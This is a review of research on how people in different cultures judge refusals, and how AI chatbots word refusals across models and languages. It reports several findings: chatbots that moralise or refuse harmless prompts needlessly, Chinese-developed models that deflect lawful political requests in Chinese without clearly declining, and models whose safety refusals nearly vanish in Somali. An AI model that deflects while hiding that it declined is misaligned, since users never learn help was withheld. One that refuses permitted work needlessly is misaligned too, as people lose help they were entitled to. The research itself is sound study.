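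## How people from different backgrounds judge the same refusal

The Italian students who refused a stranger's request used praise much less often than the Americans did, but they might still enjoy hearing it. People may avoid a phrase because it would sound odd coming from them, yet accept it from a foreigner or a machine. The reverse is also possible, since someone who tells white lies can dislike being lied to. Counting the phrases people use doesn't reveal how they react to hearing them, so researchers have to show the same refusal to people from different backgrounds and ask what they think of it.

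Much of the research on "perception" of refusals asks people about their own refusals. Satıç and Çiftçi (2018), in *Refusal strategies and perceptions of social factors for refusing*, interviewed 80 Turkish learners of English about what had influenced their refusals. Zhang (2012), in *Not Just a “Bu”*, asked 37 students of Chinese at an American university how confident they were that their refusals were appropriate. Such studies can't show how anyone else would judge the refusals.

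### Six refusals marked by a hundred teachers

In *Pragmatic Rating of L2 Refusal*, Alemi and Tajeddin (2013) had 100 English teachers rate each of six English refusals by Iranian students from 1 (very unsatisfactory) to 5 (most appropriate) and give reasons. Half the teachers were native speakers from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and half were Iranians teaching in Iran.

| What the student refused | The student's answer | Native speakers' average | Iranians' average | Native speakers' commonest comment |
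|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's invitation to lunch | Has promised to meet friends; "Can I bother you some other time?" | 3.32 | 4.02 | Cultural problem (24 of 52) |
| A classmate's request for lecture notes | Needs the notes; "Why don't you try to attend the classes regularly?" | 2.94 | 3.00 | Politeness (30 of 50) |
| An old friend's suggestion of sharing a car to work | "I'd love to but I can't. You are dear to me" | 2.58 | 3.50 | Explanation (28 of 49) |
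| A colleague's invitation to a gallery | "Sorry, but I can't come. I've some things I should take care of" | 2.56 | 3.50 | Explanation (18 of 44) |
| A cleaner's apology and offer to pay for a broken vase | "Hey, accidents happen. Don't worry about that. OK?" | 2.08 | 3.18 | Not a refusal (32 of 32) |
| An older sister's invitation to dinner | "I'm so busy. Excuse me." | 2.06 | 2.56 | Explanation (20 of 51) |

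The Iranians were more generous overall, with an average of 3.29 against 2.59. After a correction for running several tests at once, the difference holds for four of the six refusals. (Alemi and Tajeddin say five, but the two groups gave the refusal about the notes almost the same mark.)

That refusal ranked second among the native speakers and second from last among the Iranians. The Iranians rated every other answer at least half a point higher than the native speakers did, but this one only 0.06 higher, so they may have minded the rebuke more. Alemi and Tajeddin suggest that the native speakers judged it by its directness and the Iranians by its politeness. This doesn't fit their own count, in which most comments from both groups concerned politeness.

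The sentence about skipping classes is also the only one of the six that turns down a request and the only one that criticises the asker, so it is the closest to a chatbot refusal that lectures the user. But one sentence is very little evidence of a difference between Iranians and native English speakers.

The native speakers and the Iranians cared about reasons about equally, with explanation accounting for 30% and 28% of their comments. Politeness accounted for 45% of the Iranians' comments but 21% of the native speakers'. The native speakers also named faults that no Iranian mentioned, including dishonesty (8 comments) and a "cultural problem" (33 comments).

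Five of the comments about dishonesty concerned the shared car. The teachers had read that the student simply preferred to travel alone, so they knew that "I'd love to" was untrue. The old friend wouldn't have known, and a chatbot's user seldom knows the real reason for a refusal either. The Iranians' silence about dishonesty doesn't show that they don't care about honesty, because they made fewer than half as many comments in total. *Listener perception of appropriateness of L1 and L2 refusals in English* (Kostromitina and Miao, 2024) mentions a later study of 60 Iranian teachers that covered sincerity as well as politeness.

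Most of the comments about culture concerned the answer to the professor, and Alemi and Tajeddin trace them to the word "bother". One native speaker suggested "Can I take you up on your offer some other time?", which makes the same proposal more idiomatically. The native speakers still gave the original refusal their highest average rating. They noticed the foreign phrasing and apparently forgave it, perhaps because the student was warm and gave a specific excuse. A chatbot whose Korean refusals follow English habits might also sound foreign without giving much offence.

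However, the teachers were judging refusals in English. An Iranian who teaches English may apply the manners taught in English textbooks, and might rate the same refusals differently in Persian. Response rates also differed between the groups. Of the 800 native speakers Alemi and Tajeddin contacted, 50 completed the questionnaire, compared with 50 of 106 Iranians.

Individual raters also have biases, or steady tendencies to mark certain kinds of answer up or down. Alemi and Tajeddin review research on language tests in which some raters remained harsher than others even after training. The studies they review disagree about whether native speakers are harsher, and in one study of Korean as a foreign language, each rater showed a different pattern of bias. They later looked for bias among 51 native English teachers in *Criteria and Bias in Native English Teachers’ Assessment of L2 Pragmatic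 Appropriacy* (2014), but those teachers rated apologies rather than refusals. In *Native and Non-native English Teachers’ Rating Criteria and Variation in the Assessment*, Alemi and Rezanejad (2014) repeated the comparison of native and non-native teachers, this time using compliments.

### Being asked again

A teacher scoring a refusal doesn't have to respond to it. Someone who is refused in conversation can accept the refusal or try again, and people disagree about whether trying again is rude.

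In *Pragmalinguistic and Sociopragmatic Variation*, Elias summarises a 2008 study by Félix-Brasdefer in which 20 men, all advanced learners of Spanish, turned down invitations in role plays and then explained what they had been thinking. Most hadn't expected the other person to insist, because they considered insisting rude or bothersome. Félix-Brasdefer attributed this to their habits in English. Some, however, knew that Latin Americans insist more than Americans do.

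Spanish speakers often see insistence differently. Elias cites research by Félix-Brasdefer in which Mexican men didn't treat it as a threat to face. Elias also cites research by María Elena Placencia in Quito, where families and friends insisted to show affection. Younger people in Quito were less tolerant of it. In *La insistencia en la cultura mexicana* (2020), 80 Mexican students acted out eight situations and then discussed them in interviews. They found insistence polite in some situations and impolite in others.

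Elias's participants were nine people in the United States who had grown up with Spanish at home. All nine expected a friend to repeat an invitation and found it acceptable. They also accepted insistence from an academic adviser, because the adviser wanted them to graduate on time. But six didn't expect a boss to repeat an invitation, and the participants didn't find it acceptable when the boss did.

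One person may take "I can't" as final, while another takes the same words as the start of a friendly negotiation. This applies only loosely to chatbots. Someone who repeats an invitation shows that they want the guest to come, but someone who asks a chatbot again for a forged medical certificate is mostly trying to get the certificate. Still, someone who is used to insisting may not see a second request as hostile or even impolite. One of Elias's participants often gave in to friends out of guilt, but a chatbot that refuses for safety reasons should not give in when a user insists.

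### Listeners with four first languages

Kostromitina and Miao ran a larger test, and the refusals in it were all responses to requests. They played 40 recordings to 184 undergraduates whose first language was English, Chinese, Spanish or an Indian language. In half the recordings the speaker told a professor that they wouldn't give a class presentation, and in the other half they told an employer that they wouldn't cover for a co-worker. Ten of the 20 speakers were native speakers of English and ten of Mandarin, and all spoke in English. The students rated how appropriate each refusal was. (The researchers describe the scale as having nine points in one place and seven in another.)

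Spanish speakers gave an average score of 5.6, English speakers 5.5, Chinese speakers 4.8 and the eight speakers of Indian languages 4.6. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the margins of error were more than a point either way, so there could still be real differences. Differences between individual listeners accounted for about 26% of the variation in scores, and first language for about 8%.

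This looks like good news for a single refusal style, but the researchers were answering a different question. A listener's score can be broken down roughly like this:

score = S + G + SG + L + noise

Kostromitina and Miao estimated how well listeners rated each style of refusal overall, how generous each language group was with refusals in general, and how generous each individual listener was. Their model had no term for a group's extra liking or dislike of a particular style, so their results can't show whether Chinese speakers and English speakers preferred different styles. Of these effects, only the missing one bears directly on whether one style suits everyone. The Iranian teachers' relatively low mark for the rebuke would be an example of it, if the same pattern also appeared with other refusals.

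The estimates of S are useful in their own right. The researchers sorted the refusals by how they began:

| How the refusal began | Estimated score |
|---|---|
| A wish, always "I wish I could" | 6.4 |
| Regret or apology | 5.8 |
| Disagreement | 5.4 |
| An alternative | 5.3 |
| A plain indirect statement, such as "I'm not sure if I'll be able to" | 5.2 |
| A principle | 5.1 |
| A reason | 5.0 |
| "I can't" | 5.0 |
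| A blunt refusal, such as "I have to decline" | 4.7 |

Refusals that began with a reason scored almost the same as those that began with "I can't", so putting the direct statement first seems to have done little harm. Starting with an apology or a wish seems to have helped. The researchers coded only the first element, so "I'm sorry, but I can't" counted as an apology, and a high score for apologies doesn't mean listeners wanted the "can't" removed. They didn't test the differences between openings for statistical significance, and most are small compared with the margins of error.

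The students heard people refuse a professor or an employer, so deference may have seemed more necessary than it would from a chatbot. An honest chatbot would also usually have to avoid the best-rated opening. None of the speakers began by changing the subject, hedging or joking, so the ratings don't measure reactions to an evasive opening.

### Why the most indirect form isn't the most polite

In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), Blum-Kulka tested the common assumption that more indirect speech is more polite. Hebrew and English speakers read a description of a situation and rated the directness and politeness of different ways of making a request.

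Hints were the most indirect form in both languages, with average indirectness scores of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. A hint might be "It's stuffy in here" from someone who wants a window opened. Set phrases such as "Can you open the window?" scored only 3.0 and 2.7, because people recognise them as requests even though they are literally questions. Both groups rated the set phrases as the most polite, hints as less polite, and direct requests as impolite.

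Blum-Kulka's explanation is that a hint imposes on the hearer, who has to work out what the speaker wants. A set phrase looks indirect but takes the hearer almost no effort to understand. Blum-Kulka's stronger version of the argument is that clarity is part of politeness everywhere, and the weaker version is that cultures differ in how much weight they give clarity. The Americans rated hints as more polite than the Israelis did, which Blum-Kulka links to the value Hebrew speakers place on *dugri*, or straight talk. That difference fits the weaker version, but two languages are too few to decide between the versions.

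If refusals work the same way, a softened but clear "I'm afraid I can't write that" should seem more polite than either a bare "No" or "Employers often check these things". The analogy is imperfect because, although the hearer has to work out what any hint means, a hinted refusal also spares them an explicit no, and some people may think that is worth the effort. Ruytenbeek notes in *Indirectness* that researchers have concentrated on indirect requests since the late 1970s, so there is much less evidence about refusals.

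Blum-Kulka's account also suggests why the same indirect refusal could seem polite to one reader and evasive to another. Some readers recognize the unfinished Japanese "writing one would be a little…" as a set phrase, while others have to interpret it as a hint. How the refusal comes across depends on how much work a particular reader has to do to understand it, which a linguist can't determine from the words alone.

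Some evidence suggests that vagueness can be a drawback even where people value subtlety. In a 1994 analysis of politeness in Mandarin refusals, summarised by Zhang, Liao recognised a tradition of refusing subtly but also included sincerity and economy among the principles of politeness. Liao considered it more polite to suggest an alternative than to give a vague reason. However, a 1996 study by Chen found that native English speakers thought truthfulness, directness and clarity mattered most in a refusal, while advanced Chinese learners of English were more concerned with being indirect, preserving face and avoiding embarrassment. Chen studied beliefs about how people should refuse, which don't always predict how people react to an actual refusal.

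### Rude, evasive or both

People who call a refusal rude mean that the speaker treated them badly, while those who call it evasive mean that the speaker hid the decision or the reason for it. Researchers who ask only how "appropriate" a refusal is can't tell which complaint led to a low score, but the teachers' comments give some idea.

An indirect refusal can still be rude. The refusal about the lecture notes drew the most complaints about politeness from both groups, although the student never says that they won't lend the notes. They give a true and clear reason, and then criticise the classmate. Brevity also bothered people. Of the native speakers' 51 comments on "I'm so busy. Excuse me", 12 were about politeness, and others were about a missing apology or thanks.

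"I'd love to but I can't. You are dear to me" is a direct and very affectionate refusal, but it gives no reason, and the native speakers complained mainly about that. The answer about the gallery also includes an outright "I can't come", and the most common complaint was again about the explanation, which was only that the student had things to take care of. A speaker can therefore say no outright and still seem evasive about why. This preference wasn't limited to native English speakers, since one Iranian teacher commented that it was better to speak frankly about the main reason than to evade the issue.

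The same answer can count as a refusal or an acceptance, depending on what the reader thinks is being offered. In all their comments on the answer to the cleaner, the native speakers said that the student hadn't refused anything. Takahashi and Beebe counted much the same answer as a refusal of the offer to pay. According to the instructions in Alemi and Tajeddin's version, the student didn't accept the apology, but the teachers read the answer as accepting it.

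A chatbot that says only "I can't help with that" makes its decision clear but gives no reason. This evidence suggests that a warm opening would address some complaints of rudeness, but not the complaint about the missing reason. A moral comment would give a reason of sorts, but it could provoke the same reaction as the classmate's rebuke.

Explaining more may not suit everyone either. *Proficiency effects on L2 Arabic refusals*, by Al Masaeed, Taguchi and Tamimi, compared how 45 American learners of Arabic and 15 native speakers in Jordan refused a friend who wanted to borrow $150, a boss who wanted three extra hours of work and a neighbour who wanted to borrow a car. The native speakers tended to give the friend and the boss vague reasons, while the learners preferred specific ones. Advanced learners also spoke for so long that, in the researchers' view, they could seem to be lecturing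 or criticising the other person.

If that is right, a detailed explanation that an English speaker takes as openness could annoy an Arabic speaker. But the researchers inferred this from the wording and didn't ask Jordanians. Three teachers of Arabic did rate how appropriate the refusals were, but their scale also included grammatical errors, and they discussed their disagreements until they agreed. Settling disagreements this way is sensible for grading students, but it discards the differences of opinion that matter here.

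### What a decisive study would need

There is much less research on how people judge refusals than on how they refuse. Linguists have counted the semantic formulas in refusals in at least a dozen languages, but most of the direct ratings described here are of English refusals. Some researchers have combined the two approaches, as Félix-Brasdefer did in a book on Mexico and the United States. None of the rating studies described here had speakers of several languages judge matching refusals in their own languages, which is the comparison a developer would most like to see.

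A decisive study might have native speakers of Korean, Persian, German and English write refusals of the same few requests in their own language. They would keep the facts the same but vary whether the refusal says no outright, whether it gives a specific reason and whether it criticises the asker, which makes eight versions of each refusal. Using several requests would keep the result from depending on one unlucky phrase, like "bother".

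Other native speakers would then read the refusals without being told that they were refusals or what the real reasons were. They would first say whether the asker would get what was requested, then rate the reply's rudeness and evasiveness separately. Some of the replies should be ordinary acceptances, to show how generously each group rates replies in general. Each reader should see both plain and hinted refusals, so that their own generosity cancels out when researchers compare the two. Because individuals vary so much, the study would need hundreds of readers per language, of different ages and from different regions. Randomly assigning bilingual readers to one of their languages would help separate the effect of language from that of upbringing.

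Suppose German readers rated the plain version 0.1 points ruder than the hinted one, and Korean readers rated it 0.9 points ruder. The 0.8-point difference would be the SG that earlier studies couldn't measure, and it would give a developer a reason to soften refusals in Korean. But if a quarter of the Korean readers also thought the hinted version meant yes, the developer should soften the surrounding wording and keep the explicit no.

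## Whether people expect a machine to refuse as a person would

A Korean speaker who resents a blunt refusal from a colleague may not mind one from a ticket machine. People soften refusals partly because of rank, because they may need each other's help later, and because a rude refusal makes them look bad. A chatbot has no rank, needs no favours and has no reputation among the user's colleagues. However, some users talk to the same chatbot every day, and the company behind it can lose customers. It is unclear whether users set aside the manners they expect of people or apply them to chatbots out of habit.

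### Servant, expert, official or stranger

The user with flu who wants a forged medical certificate might write in Japanese. Japanese speakers refuse superiors and juniors differently, so a suitable refusal depends on whether the user sees the chatbot as a superior, a junior or something else. The entries below are inferences from studies of people.

| The user sees the chatbot as | How a Japanese speaker in that role might refuse | Position this favours |
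|---|---|---|
| A servant or assistant | Humble grammar, a full apology, a vague reason, and perhaps no explicit no | Following local norms |
| An expert, such as a doctor | Sympathy, then the reason, then a statement that they can't write it | Fixed content with varying wording |
| An official at a counter | A brief formal apology, the regulation, and a statement that it isn't possible | One clear style, apart from the formal grammar |
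| A stranger of equal rank | Polite grammar, with an amount of softening that is hard to predict | Fixed content with varying wording, if any |

The description of how a servant would refuse has the best support, because Japanese speakers express more regret when refusing people of higher status and leave more of those refusals unfinished. The description of an expert's refusal is based on an employer turning down a request for a raise, which is not quite the same as a doctor refusing a patient. The description of an official's refusal is mostly guesswork. For the stranger, *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024) explains that Japanese honorific language shows respect to outsiders as well as superiors, and that speakers who misuse it can sound rude.

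Rank matters even sooner in Korean, because verb endings mark the relationship between speaker and listener. A developer has to choose a level of formality before the chatbot can refuse anything. The formal endings that bank clerks use would probably suit all four roles, but the developer would still have to choose the apology and the reason.

An instruction to "follow Japanese norms" is therefore incomplete until someone decides what role the chatbot has. Users may disagree about this, and the same person may treat it as a secretary when editing a letter and as a doctor when asking about pills. A developer could keep the grammar formal throughout and vary the sympathy and apology with the request, which fits the middle position better than the other two.

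### Whether people are polite to computers

A theory called "computers are social actors", which Clifford Nass and colleagues developed in the 1990s, leads many designers to assume that human manners carry over to machines. According to the theory, people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know they have no feelings. In a 1994 experiment, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Students who then rated the computer's teaching on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, while those who rated it on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. People tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher is the one asking, so the researchers concluded that the students were being polite to the computer.

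Each group had only ten students. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. An earlier study, *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, found that 25 users of handheld devices were harsher about a device when it was present. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to replicate a related 1999 experiment, and that attempt also failed.

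Heyselaar suspects that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. If so, users may come to care less about a chatbot's manners as they get used to it, which would favour one plain style. But Heyselaar deliberately used a desktop computer that never called itself "I". A chatbot that converses in fluent Korean gives people far more reason to treat it socially. Heyselaar also notes that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite on both.

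The bigger limitation is that these experiments test whether people are polite to a machine, while a developer needs to know whether people expect it to be polite to them. A user who never thanks a chatbot can still resent being lectured by it. Elise Duffau and co-authors found that perceptions of politeness depend partly on whether people believe they are talking to a person or an artificial agent, according to UC Santa Cruz's summary, *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness*. Students' ratings of recorded human refusals may therefore not hold for the same words from a chatbot.

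### Bad news from people and from machines

*The rise of chatbots* (Yu, Xiong and Shen, 2022) reports six marketing studies in which customers whose requests were turned down judged the service less harshly if they had dealt with a chatbot instead of a human agent. CUHK Business School's *AI vs. humans* describes one of these studies, in which 200 university students in south China received gift vouchers from a fictitious company. They could ask a chatbot or a human representative for a different gift, but everyone got the default one. The students accepted this more readily from the chatbot.

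The researchers attribute the result to customers expecting less flexibility from a chatbot. A person who says no might have been able to make an exception, whereas a chatbot seems only to be following a rule. The chatbot is therefore in the same position as the official, which favours a plain refusal that cites the rule. However, the study dates from 2022, when most customer-service chatbots followed scripts. People now know that a language model can write almost anything, so its refusal may look more like a choice. A user who rewords a forbidden request and gets an answer will also conclude that the rule is flexible.

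The chatbot's advantage disappeared when the agent apologised with emotion. Customers could find an emotional apology less sincere from a chatbot than from a person, but they found an unemotional one equally sincere from both. This is a problem for developers who want to copy local manners closely. A heartfelt apology that works for a Japanese shop assistant could sound false from a machine, so a conventional "I'm sorry" is probably safer. Some participants were Chinese, so the results don't come only from Western customers, but the researchers didn't compare countries.

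Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, in *Bad News?*, found a similar pattern with prices and other offers. Customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI rather than a person, but they responded better to a person when the offer was better than expected. Drawing on this and other research, the American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* warns that making an AI more humanlike can arouse suspicion when it delivers unexpected bad news.

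Machines do less well when the decision is about the customer personally. In *Thumbs Up or Down*, Yalcin, Lim and colleagues ran ten studies of decisions such as whether to accept an application. People were less pleased to be accepted by an algorithm than by a person, but the difference was smaller when they were rejected. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explained in *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* (Knowledge at Wharton) that rejected customers protect their self-worth by blaming whoever or whatever made the decision.

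A refusal to forge a certificate partly resembles both kinds of decision. The chatbot can cite a rule, as with the gift, but the refusal also implies that the user asked for something improper. A moral comment emphasizes that implication and might remove any advantage the chatbot gains from seeming rule-bound, though none of these experiments tested this.

The differences may also be modest. Aalborg University Business School reports an analysis of 327 experiments with almost 282,000 participants, which found that customers often behave much the same with machines as with people. A developer can't assume that users will excuse a chatbot's rudeness just because it is a machine.

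### Robots that decline improper requests

In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) tested the wording of a robot's refusals. They asked 31 people from an American university community to play a worker who makes improper requests of the robot while a teammate is out of the room. The worker might ask for the teammate's pay code or ask the robot to agree that the teammate is unqualified. Each participant heard four kinds of answer to four requests and rated them on seven-point scales.

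| The robot's answer | Appropriateness | Likely effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.11 | 5.32 |
| An apology and a formal reminder that "on this team, we don't ask such things" | 5.85 | 5.00 |
| A teasing reply that begins "Hey friend" | 4.62 | 4.12 |
| "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.62 | 3.65 |

Mott and colleagues conclude that robots should be direct and formal, which fits a single clear style. But in the answer participants rated most appropriate, the listener has to infer the refusal from the apology and the team's rule, so the result supports formality more clearly than it supports an explicit no. The blunt answer also scolds the worker, so the experiment can't show how people would rate a plain "I can't give you that".

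The seriousness of the request mattered too. For the pay code, the blunt and formal answers were rated about equally appropriate, at 5.77 and 5.87. For the insult to the teammate, the blunt answer fell to 4.45 while the formal one stayed at 5.68. Mott and colleagues suggest that people may think a robot lacks the standing to rebuke them, because they expect more power over robots than over humans in the same role. On that view, the robot is something like a servant, but people expect it to be formal and straightforward, unlike the Japanese servant who hints. No human gave the same answers, so a colleague who began with "Hey friend" might have been rated just as poorly.

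People still dislike a machine telling them what to do. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people told a chatbot about plans such as eating a large pizza. Flat corrections such as "You should not eat a large pizza" provoked more anger and a stronger sense of lost freedom than polite suggestions, though participants found the polite version dull. Because the chatbot was correcting the users' own plans, these replies were closer to a moral lecture than to a simple refusal.

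A doctor who admits to not knowing something can seem more trustworthy about everything else, but Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no such effect for an AI system in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. Each of their 599 participants evaluated 18 replies from a system that refused often, occasionally or never. Participants didn't consider the answers more accurate when the system sometimes refused. They were also less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than correct ones.

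Giving a reason for a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. These refusals were about missing or conflicting information, so the result may not apply to refusals based on safety rules. If it does, developers shouldn't rely on good explanations to satisfy users in a language where the model refuses too often.

### Attitudes to chatbots in different countries

No published study seems to have shown the same AI refusals to users in several countries and compared their reactions. Researchers have mostly compared general attitudes toward AI. A 2025 article in the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, based on two studies with 1,659 people in total, reported that people from East Asian backgrounds were more open to bonding socially with conversational AI than people from European or American backgrounds.

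Comparisons of China and the United States show a similar pattern. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* analysed about a million social media discussions. Chinese users generally wrote positively about conversational agents and considered those with a voice or a body warmer and more competent, while Americans treated agents more as tools and were ambivalent about them. In *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance*, Chinese participants rated service robots as more humanlike and warmer than Americans did, but both groups rated the robots' competence about the same.

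Chinese users might expect a chatbot to refuse as tactfully as a person would, which would favour following local norms, but they might also expect less tact from a machine. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* speculates that, because Chinese culture places a high value on face, socially anxious people may find it easier to trust a chatbot, which doesn't judge them. The study didn't test this idea, but if it is right, a refusal from a chatbot might embarrass them less than one from a person, and a plain style would do less harm.

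Findings about Japan are also mixed. In *Coimagining the Future of Voice Assistants with Cultural Sensitivity* (2024), people in Japan and the United States made up conversations with a future voice assistant. In both countries, some of the imagined assistants gave opinions and even contradicted the user rather than simply deferring. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* notes that earlier studies of Japanese attitudes to robots mostly found negative views on only one part of a standard questionnaire, and on a different part each time.

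### A foreigner who speaks perfectly

Users may treat a chatbot more like a foreigner than a local. People often make allowances for second-language speakers, as the native English-speaking teachers apparently did for the Iranian student's odd use of "bother". People who use English as a common language, such as a Korean engineer and a Brazilian supplier, can't rely on shared manners and may care more about being understood. If users gave a chatbot the same latitude, one clear style could work in every language, even if it sounded slightly foreign.

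Listeners excuse a foreigner's apparent rudeness partly because they can hear that the speaker is foreign. An accent or a grammatical mistake suggests that the rudeness may be accidental. Jenny Thomas warned in 1983 that when a foreigner speaks fluently, people are likely to blame apparent rudeness on ill will instead of poor command of the language. A chatbot that writes flawless Korean shows no such signs of being foreign, so people might excuse it less readily than a second-year student of Korean.

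Users know that they are talking to a machine, and many know that an American company made it. They might therefore excuse its unfamiliar manners, as they might excuse those of someone with a foreign accent. Researchers could test this by showing Korean readers identical refusals attributed to a Korean, a fluent foreigner, a Korean company's chatbot or an American company's chatbot. If all four annoyed readers equally, developers would have good reason to follow Korean manners closely. If readers excused only the American chatbot, its developer could use a plainer style than a Korean competitor could.

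Any allowance people make for a chatbot probably covers its phrasing more than its judgement. A Korean user might overlook a misplaced apology but still resent a lecture. Seeing the chatbot as foreign also doesn't make its hints easier to understand. If tolerance is partial, the middle position looks best, because the chatbot could refuse outright and use ordinary Korean courtesies without having to pass for a Korean.

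## How AI models decline in different languages and what users understand

Researchers have studied the wording of chatbot refusals much more thoroughly in English than in other languages. The most detailed study, by Li and colleagues, used only English prompts. They took 68 of their 200 harmful prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, which they filtered for English, and 132 from SORRY-Bench, a standard test of whether models refuse. Their figures describe how 16 models refuse English speakers and may not match the refusals a Korean user gets.

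### Refusals in English

The researchers coded each reply in three layers. They first recorded whether the model did the task fully, partly or not at all. For the 77% of replies that didn't do it, they recorded the main reason the model gave. Finally, they coded whether the wording was explicit or implicit and which of eleven other features it had, such as an apology, a hedge, or an explanation before the refusal.

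About 90% of the refusals were explicit, none contained hedges, and only 3% began with an explanation. The Americans in Takahashi and Beebe's questionnaire averaged about four direct formulas in twelve refusals, so these models are much blunter in English than those Americans were. The comparison is rough, because the Americans were mostly turning down invitations, offers and suggestions, while many of the prompts given to the models asked for help with violence, hatred or sexual abuse, which few people would soften their refusal of.

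Even the implicit refusals were often fairly plain. Li and colleagues classed "I don't feel comfortable" and "My guidelines won't allow me to do it" as implicit because neither directly negates the requested action. Most readers would recognise both as a no, so users probably had to work out the answer in fewer than 10% of cases.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the share of each model's refusals that had a given feature.

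| Model | Explicit | Apology | Explanation first | Calls the request wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 94% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 98% | 4% | 0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 80% | 40% | 12% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 4% | 13% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 61% | 5% | 72% |

The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were the least explicit, with between 22% and 34% of their refusals implicit. Details of training probably matter more here than Chinese manners carrying over into English. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an American model, was close behind at 20%, and the smaller Qwen model apologised in 14% of its refusals while the larger one did so in 61%.

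Other companies' models did not show the same fall in apologies as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta's Llama 3.1 models never apologised, and xAI's Grok 4.20 still did so in a quarter of its refusals. Someone who switches from one company's chatbot to another's can therefore get quite different styles of refusal, even in English.

Every model except GPT-4o and the two Llama models described the request as wrong in at least 55% of its refusals. OpenAI asks its models not to preach, and although calling a request illegal isn't always preaching, 61% is a lot. About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm also contained a moral judgement. Some refusals expressed concern. When a user asked where to stab someone in order to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and recommended a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues think that even this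 kind of advice can come across as condemnation, because it treats the request as a symptom, but they didn't ask any users how they took it.

Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, including 77 refusals, to check GPT-5.5, the LLM judge that did nearly all of this coding. Its kappa was 0.93 for apologies, close to perfect agreement, but only 0.55 for explanations placed first, even though it matched the humans on 96% of the replies. Agreement can be this high despite the low kappa because such explanations are so rare in English that a judge that never reported one would also be right nearly every time. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, missed both of the explanations placed first that the humans had found among the replies it coded, and its kappa was −0.02, slightly worse than chance.

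Nobody can tell from a handful of examples how well either judge would handle a language in which models often explain first. The finding that they rarely do so in English is probably safe. The researchers repeated the collection three months later with 13 of the models and a partly new set of prompts, and the pattern of features hardly changed. (The other three models, including GPT-5.3, had already disappeared from the service they were using.)

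### Refusing less often in other languages

A researcher comparing how a model refuses in two languages first has to check that it refuses in both. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) gave four older open-weight models 100 prompts in English and 100 in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of the English prompts but only 7% of the Somali ones. Refusal rates also fell from 83% in English to 5% in Somali for Aya 23, from 96% to 25% for Qwen 2.5, and from 100% to 60% for Gemma 2. Somali speakers who used these models would therefore have had fewer refusals to judge as polite or rude.

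Models don't always refuse most often in English. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures and found that Claude and GPT refused more often when the question was in Chinese, while two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian. In some of the replies counted as refusals, the model only said that it didn't know the person.

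Related European languages can differ as well. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that adding a mention of a supreme court to prompts that tend to trigger needless refusals made the model Apertus refuse far more in French, but the effect was much weaker in German. The researchers read the German replies to check that the model had actually helped and that their software hadn't missed an unfamiliar way of saying no.

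These differences can distort a comparison of wording. A model that refuses only 7% of Somali prompts may be refusing just the most blatant ones. Li and colleagues found that English refusals were most explicit for sexual and violent crimes, so the Somali refusals could look blunter than the English ones even if the model worded its refusals of each kind of request the same way in both languages. A fair comparison would use only requests that the model refuses in both languages.

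### Deflection in Chinese

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared the form of non-compliance in English and Chinese. They gave 216 political requests, in both languages, to four models developed in China: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. In each request an ordinary citizen wanted help with something lawful and peaceful, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece.

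When the models didn't help in English, they usually refused outright. In Chinese they deflected much more often, in 23% of answers compared with 2% in English. The researchers describe deflection as pointing the user to official channels, qualifying the answer heavily or otherwise avoiding the task without refusing it. Someone in Chengdu who wanted to organise a petition about pensions might get several paragraphs on expressing opinions lawfully and never learn that the model had declined to help.

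The 23% figure is less reliable than it looks. Under the coding rules in the paper's appendix, a reply that only sends the user to official channels counts as a refusal, and the label used for the deflection figure includes hedged replies that partly helped. A partial answer is evasive only if it hides that something is missing, and the coding didn't record whether these replies hid anything.

Two AI reviewers assigned these labels, and they seldom agreed on which replies were "partial". In the English material, at least one reviewer gave 408 replies that label, but both did so for only five. The researchers later resolved the English disagreements, but the Chinese labels are still preliminary. Labelling errors probably don't explain all of the tenfold gap between the languages, but the true share of Chinese deflections could be well above or below 23%.

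### Politeness, censorship or training data

Liu and colleagues set a third of their requests in China, a third in other real countries and a third in invented towns. In Chinese, the models refused outright 18 percentage points more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned another country. The gap grew to 32 points when partial answers also counted as failures to help. Chinese speakers' supposed preference for subtle refusals doesn't seem to explain this gap, since a tactful speaker should be as careful about a petition in Lyon as about one in Guangzhou.

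Requests about China therefore got a disproportionate share of the partial answers, which politeness alone can't explain. These answers also don't closely match how people refuse. The Mandarin speakers in Liao and Bresnahan's study kept their refusals short and often gave specific reasons, almost the opposite of a heavily qualified reply.

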